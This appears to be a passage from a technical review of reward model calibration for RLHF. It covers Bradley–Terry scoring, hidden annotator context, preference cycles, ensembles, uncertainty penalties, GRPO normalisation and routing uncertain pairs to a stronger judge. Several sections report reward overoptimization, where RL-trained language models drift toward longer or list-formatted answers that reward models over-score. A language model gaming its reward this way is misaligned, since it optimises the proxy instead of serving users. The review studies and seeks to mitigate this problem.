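In experiments with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry results with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues measure how well a model learns preference strength by correlating the true and predicted sizes of utility differences. Doubling every score leaves this correlation unchanged but makes every pair probability more extreme. A model could therefore score perfectly on this measure and still be badly calibrated.

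Some evidence suggests that annotators agree more often when their preferences are stronger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test on HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators state the strength of their preferences. The test holds out one annotator's judgement of each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all the other annotators chose the same winner. When the others' preferences were stronger, the held-out annotator was more likely to agree with them. The result doesn't cover pairs on which the others disagreed among themselves.

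### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge received.

They prove that when hidden context affects the choices, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, their average probability of beating the alternatives. This follows from the match between expected and observed wins described earlier, because a response with more wins against the same opponents must get a higher score.

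Suppose a language model writes a brief answer A, a good long answer B and a weaker long answer C. Of the judges, 60% like brevity and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% like detail and rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Vote share | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

No single set of scores can reproduce these vote shares. A has the same share against B as against C, so B and C would need equal scores, but then the model would predict that B beats C only half the time. Most judges prefer A to B, but the fitted model gives B the higher score because B has the higher average win rate. B's average is 70% because everyone prefers it to C, while A's is 60%. If the data contained only comparisons of A and B, the model would correctly give A a probability of 0.60.

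The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and response scores that can vary independently of each other. A neural network trained on one pair per prompt doesn't satisfy these conditions, so its scores tend to follow the Borda count but may not match it exactly. In a simulation with a single numerical input, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

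The Borda count can also differ from the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant for low-income students, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Including the information adds 1.2 units on average, but only 20% of users prefer the response that includes it, so its margin is −1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from choices alone.

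They also looked for hidden context in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's utility, and calculated the share of the variation in utility that the text explained. It was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The models' input did not include which question the annotators had answered, so the lower share for the combined data is what hidden context should produce.

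### Cyclic preferences

Majority preferences can be circular even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one third of judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, and so gives every pair a probability of 0.5.

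Such a cycle can't be arbitrarily strong if every judge ranks the responses consistently. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three vote shares can't add up to more than 2. If each share were 0.8, some judges' own choices would have to be circular. Halpern and colleagues prove that checking whether consistent judges could have produced a given set of vote shares is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of responses grows.

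Wavering can also produce cycles by chance. A judge who picked their usual favourite 80% of the time on each of three pairs would give circular answers 16% of the time, even if their underlying ranking were consistent. To show that a judge's tastes are circular, researchers would need repeated judgements on all three pairs.

HelpSteer2 can't provide this evidence, because it has only two responses per prompt and a cycle needs three. Its judges also rated each response separately, and one person's ratings can't form a cycle. The PersonalLLM dataset has more responses per prompt, but its ten judges are reward models, so each judge is consistent by construction.

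### Pairwise calibration with several reward models

In the example with brief and long answers, two sets of scores can reproduce all three vote shares exactly, but one set cannot. One reward model ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

Halpern and colleagues build ensembles on this principle. Each reward model votes for the response it scores higher, and a response's predicted vote share is the total weight of the models that vote for it. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, a response's predicted share matches the share of judges who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

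They prove that an ensemble can achieve an error of ε with a number of models proportional to 1/ε, however many judges there are. The models need not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of judges can produce the same vote shares.

Training adds one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the vote shares.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share on each pair.
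3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors.
4. Adjust the weights of all the models to minimise the squared error, then return to step 2.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight models in this way on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. They compared the ensembles with a theoretical single model that always votes for the majority's choice. On a pair with a 70–30 split, that model's squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Ensembles of two to four models had lower error than this baseline on all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

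The baseline is weaker than an ordinary reward model because it can only predict vote shares of 0 or 1. A Bradley–Terry model that gave the favourite a probability of 0.7 would have no error on the same pair. The experiment therefore shows that several all-or-nothing votes are better than one, but not whether the ensemble is better calibrated than a single model's pair probabilities. The ensemble has a clear advantage only where no single set of scores fits the vote shares, and the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

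Measured error can't fall to zero, because the observed shares are noisy. If the true share is 0.7 and four judges vote, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4 ≈ 0.05.

### A separate temperature for each value group

Instead of leaving the groups hidden, a developer can tell the model about them. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, sort preference labels by the values they appear to express and give each value group k its own temperature, u_k. For a label in that group, the pair probability is

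σ((r_k(A) − r_k(B)) / u_k).

Temperatures alone couldn't represent the judges who disagree about brief and long answers because, as in temperature scaling, they never change which response is more likely to be preferred. Parappan and Henao's scores also depend on the group, so their model can score A higher in one group and B higher in another.

They tested calibration on Anthropic's data by fitting a straight line to each group's reliability diagram. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher slope means underconfidence. Their model had an average slope of 1.00 and an accuracy of 64%, compared with 1.13 and 61% for a baseline that ignored values.

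The temperatures may not explain much of this improvement, because another baseline, with a separate output layer for each value group, reached a slope of 0.96 and an accuracy of 63%. To use any of these group-based models on a new pair, a developer must decide which values should apply.

### Soft labels in classification

A classifier can learn from disagreement without these difficulties. In DICES-990, one of the classification datasets that Parappan and Henao used, 60 people rated each of 990 chatbot conversations as unsafe, unsure or safe. If 30 people call a conversation unsafe, 10 are unsure and 20 call it safe, the shares form a soft label of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33. The cross-entropy loss for that conversation is lowest when the classifier predicts these shares.

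Discarding disagreement among raters can make a classifier overconfident. On DICES-990, a classifier trained only on majority labels had an average calibration slope of 0.74 across demographic groups. Parappan and Henao's model, which learned from the individual ratings, had a slope of 1.02.

The soft label for one conversation doesn't restrict the label for the next, so the loss allows any combination of shares across the dataset. Vote shares are soft labels for pairs, but a reward model calculates every pair's probability from one score per response, so it can't match the judges' vote shares for the brief and long answers. A classifier that takes both responses as input could give those three pairs their correct probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 1, but it would not produce a score for each response.

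## Whether calibrated confidence improves the use of a reward model

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is true for best-of-N sampling with a single reward model, because recalibrating the scores with any increasing function doesn't change which response scores highest.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) proves this for a method that fits a reward model's scores to each rater's scale by applying a slope and an offset. The order stays the same as long as the slope is positive. In a test on 1,394 raters, the reward model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly, both with personal slopes and offsets and with one slope and offset for everyone. The personal adjustments still lowered the average Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7%, and most of that reduction came from a minority of raters.

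When a developer averages several reward models' scores in best-of-N sampling, the scale each model uses can affect which response is chosen. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.8. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so A wins. Doubling the second model's scores doesn't change how it ranks the responses, but it raises B's average to 0.8, so B wins.

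### Average rewards and the size of the penalty

Reinforcement learning maximises an average reward, so the size of each reward matters. Suppose one style of answering always earns a reward of 1, and another has an even chance of earning 0 or 1.8. The second style averages 0.9, so training favours the first. Exponentiating the rewards keeps every response in the same rank order. But the first style now earns 2.72 and the second averages (1 + 6.05)/2 = 3.52, so training favours the second.

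Ranking responses correctly would be enough if the language model could choose the best response to each prompt independently and training did not penalize it for moving away from the starting model. In practice, the same parameters produce all its responses, so a change that helps on one prompt may hurt on another.

Some ordering mistakes also matter more than others. Ranking two responses in the wrong order has little effect on the language model's training if the model almost never writes either of them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary ranking accuracy wrongly treats all ordering mistakes as equally harmful. The paper's measures, which take the harm into account, usually correlated better with the trained language model's performance, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

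The size of the rewards also matters because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best language model under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling r therefore has the same effect as halving τ. If two responses start out equally likely and τ = 1, a reward margin of 0.85 gives the better one a probability of 70%. Doubling the margin raises this to 85%, and doubling τ as well brings it back to 70%.

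Temperature scaling, which divides every score by T, therefore has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by T. A developer who already tunes the penalty gains nothing from temperature scaling in this setting, even if it greatly reduces calibration error.

Tuning the penalty τ can't correct errors that differ between prompts. Suppose the correct margin is 1 on two prompts, but the reward model gives 1 on the first and 4 on the second. With τ = 1, the worse response has a probability of 27% on the first prompt but only 2% on the second. Raising τ to 4 corrects the second prompt but raises the worse response's probability on the first to 44%.

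### Normalising rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the language model write several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table shows this calculation for four groups of three responses.

| Scores | Probability that the best beats the worst | Normalised rewards |
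|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.88 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 0.98 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.505 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 0.99 | −0.93, −0.46, 1.39 |

The first three groups produce identical rewards because normalisation removes shift and scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps still matter. The fourth group has the same order but different proportions between the gaps, so training discourages the middle response, which it leaves alone in the first three groups.

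Normalisation also discards useful information about confidence. In the third group, the reward model scores the responses almost equally, yet after normalisation they affect the language model's training as strongly as the responses in the first two groups. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) subtract the group average but omit the division, so the calibrated rewards keep their scale.

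### Penalising uncertain rewards

A developer can lower the reward for responses whose reward estimates are uncertain. This can change which response has the highest score, and therefore which one best-of-N sampling selects, whereas recalibrating all scores with the same increasing function preserves their ranking.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judges. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

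- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance

The last two measure uncertainty by how much the models disagree. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, using the average eventually led to worse responses as N grew, but the other two rules avoided this. Since the average also produced large gains, only part of the improvement can come from using uncertainty.

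In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced the decline in true reward, but prevented it only when combined with the usual penalty, for which a weight of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which also limited how much the language model improved.

*Helping or Herding?* tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the best-of-N choices with ordinary outputs of the same language model. The best-of-N choices won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when the members shared the same pre-training and to 90% when each had its own. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference overall, although it helped slightly with smaller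 reward models on the same task.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. If an uncertain reward r has a known distribution, their cautious replacement for it is

−τ log E[e^(−r/τ)],

where E is the average over that distribution and τ is again the strength of the penalty. Suppose two reward models give a response scores of 1 and 3.

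| Penalty strength τ | Cautious reward | Average minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −3.00 |

The cautious reward approaches the average of 2 as the penalty gets stronger and the lowest score of 1 as it gets weaker. The variance rule is exact if the distribution is Gaussian. Here it is a good approximation when the penalty is strong, but at τ = 0.1 it gives a value far below both scores.

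The formula helps explain when calibrated uncertainty matters. Coste and colleagues chose the multiple of the variance by experiment, which can compensate for an ensemble whose disagreement is generally too large or too small. Hahami and colleagues point out that calibration becomes essential if the formula sets the multiple instead. An ensemble with twice the correct standard deviation would then produce four times the correct deduction. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't test it experimentally.

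Other recent methods apply similar caution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest of the rewards implied by several separately trained language models. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, calculated from predicted reward distributions, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty using ensembles or prompts.

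### Large margins on unfamiliar responses

A reward model can produce a large margin by extrapolating beyond its training data. Suppose it has learned to add 0.5 to the margin for every 50 extra words. A response that is 500 words longer than the other then gets a margin of 5, or a predicted 99.3% chance of being preferred, even if no training pair differed by more than 100 words. The margin is large because the response is unusually long, but no judge has confirmed that people like responses of that length.

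Reinforcement learning tends to produce such responses because it searches for whatever raises the score. In *Helping or Herding?*, about 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% of the model's responses after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

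Ensembles didn't prevent these changes because all the members rewarded them. According to the paper, ensembles often give good uncertainty estimates for close decisions but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same way. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence of reliability on unfamiliar responses, and a large margin from one model is even weaker evidence.

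An alternative is to measure how far a pair is from the training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using a model that processes both responses together. Its uncertainty value, u, is at least 1 and grows with distance from the training pairs. At similar margins, u was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on data like the training set, and the model was more likely to misrank pairs with a higher u.

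The model divides its predicted log-odds by u, but this changes confident predictions only slightly. Log-odds of 4 give a probability of 0.98 if u = 1 and 0.95 if u = 1.4. Xu and colleagues treated values of u around 1.4 as a reason to consult another judge, but a developer who looked only at the final probability would not see that u was high.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues sent pairs with a high u to DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons before choosing a winner. Their own model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 6,800 pairs. They measured confidence by distance from the training data rather than by the margin or disagreement within an ensemble. They reasoned that a stronger judge can help when the reward model lacks relevant data but may not help when people simply disagree.

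The table shows the percentage of pairs in the correct order, compared with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
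| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so equal numbers of calls don't take equal time. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds, about as long as sending it 43% at random (541 seconds). Choosing by uncertainty still gave the better result, 90.6% against 89.1%.

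The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares answers to difficult prompts, the win rate was 28.1% without the stronger judge. It rose to 29.8% when the system used uncertainty to choose 18% of comparisons for the stronger judge, and to 28.5% when it chose a similar share at random. These experiments support choosing pairs by uncertainty over choosing them at random. They don't show that choosing pairs by distance from the training data works better than choosing those with a small margin, which would take less computation.

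The method also mixes two scales of confidence. DeepSeek-R1 returns only a winner or a tie, and Xu and colleagues convert a win into a probability close to 1. If they used 0.99, every win would get a margin of 4.6, whether the choice was obvious or difficult. The size of this margin affects training because the algorithm averages the differences between responses.

Xu and colleagues suggest also sending uncertain pairs to human annotators, whose labels could then improve the reward model, but they leave this to future work.

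### Choosing which pairs to label or discard

If labels are expensive, a developer may want them for the pairs that would teach the reward model most. For a linear output layer, the formula in *RewardUQ* gives a way to estimate this. A label on a pair adds information in proportion to

p(1 − p) × d²,

where p is the pair probability and d is the difference between the two responses along the feature whose weight the developer wants to learn.

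| Pair probability p | Difference d | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.81 |

A rule that picks the pair with the smallest margin would select the first row, but the third would provide over three times as much information. The margin also doesn't show what the model has already learned. If judges split evenly on a certain kind of pair, the margin stays near zero even after hundreds of labels, so the rule keeps selecting similar pairs. Disagreement within an ensemble should fall as labels accumulate, provided its members learn from them.

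*RewardUQ* attributes the margin approach to Muldrew and colleagues, and lists several studies that use ensembles or a distribution over the output weights. It says this work suggests that uncertainty can reduce labelling costs, but that most studies adopt one method without a systematic evaluation. Lower labelling costs therefore don't establish that the method's uncertainty was well calibrated, or that another measure would have done worse.

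Developers can also use margins to discard training data. The effect on confidence depends on whether the rule uses the label. Suppose a reward model correctly gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of 1,000 pairs, and the favourite wins 700 of them. A rule that discards every pair with confidence below 75% removes all 1,000. This loses the data on close decisions but doesn't favour either outcome.

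Discarding pairs in which the recorded winner has the lower score would remove only the 300 that the favourite lost. The remaining labels would be unanimous, and a new reward model trained on them would move towards a probability of 1 that the favourite wins. This would be an improvement if the 300 labels were mistakes about which answer was correct, but it would create overconfidence if 30% of judges really preferred the other response. The margin is the same in both cases, so a developer would need to check the answers or collect more judgements to know which applied.

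### Separating calibration from accuracy

An experiment can show that calibration itself helps only if it improves calibration without also improving the ranking of responses. The ensemble and routing experiments don't do this, because both methods can change the ranking. Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but they left the effects on language model training to future work. *RewardUQ* deliberately excluded such training because many factors besides the quality of the uncertainty estimates influence training results.

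Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with calibrated rewards. Each reward was the probability that a mathematical answer was correct, not the probability that one answer would be preferred to another. A 27-billion-parameter judge produced this probability without access to the reference answer. They changed only the reward between runs. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated reward and to 76.9% with rewards based on the answer key. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 percentage points.

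The more relevant comparison is with a judge built from the same language model whose confidence came from token probabilities. Both judges were calibrated the same way, but on the trained model's answers the first had an ECE of 0.074 and the second had 0.141. The first judge also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often at every level of difficulty, so any advantage in training could have come from better ranking rather than better calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the first judge, say there is only partial evidence that it trained a better model than the second did.

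They also report that the reward worked less well on problems the language model usually failed. They attribute this to overconfidence, because the reward's average probability on those problems was 0.28 although only 17% of answers were correct. But their algorithm subtracts the average reward for each problem, so an error of 0.11 on every answer would cancel out. Overconfidence could explain the result only if the error differed between answers to the same problem.

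Raj comes closer to isolating calibration, because personal slopes and offsets can't change the order of responses for any one rater unless a slope is negative. In a reinforcement learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. A separate judge's average score was 2.16 points higher with the correction. "Calibration" here means agreement with each rater's scoring scale, not agreement between pair probabilities and judges' choices.

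Even this result could be due to a change in the scale of the rewards rather than to calibration. With one rater, the offset doesn't change which language model is best, and the slope has the same effect as changing the penalty. The correction does more than this only when slopes differ between raters, because it then changes how much each rater's preferences count. The result supports calibration only if neither rescaling all the rewards by the same factor nor retuning the penalty would have worked as well.

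A stricter experiment would apply several increasing functions to one reward model's scores, keeping their order but changing the pair probabilities. The developer would then train a language model on each version of the scores, tuning the penalty separately for each. The functions would have to change the relative sizes of the margins, because a properly tuned penalty would cancel the effect of temperature scaling.
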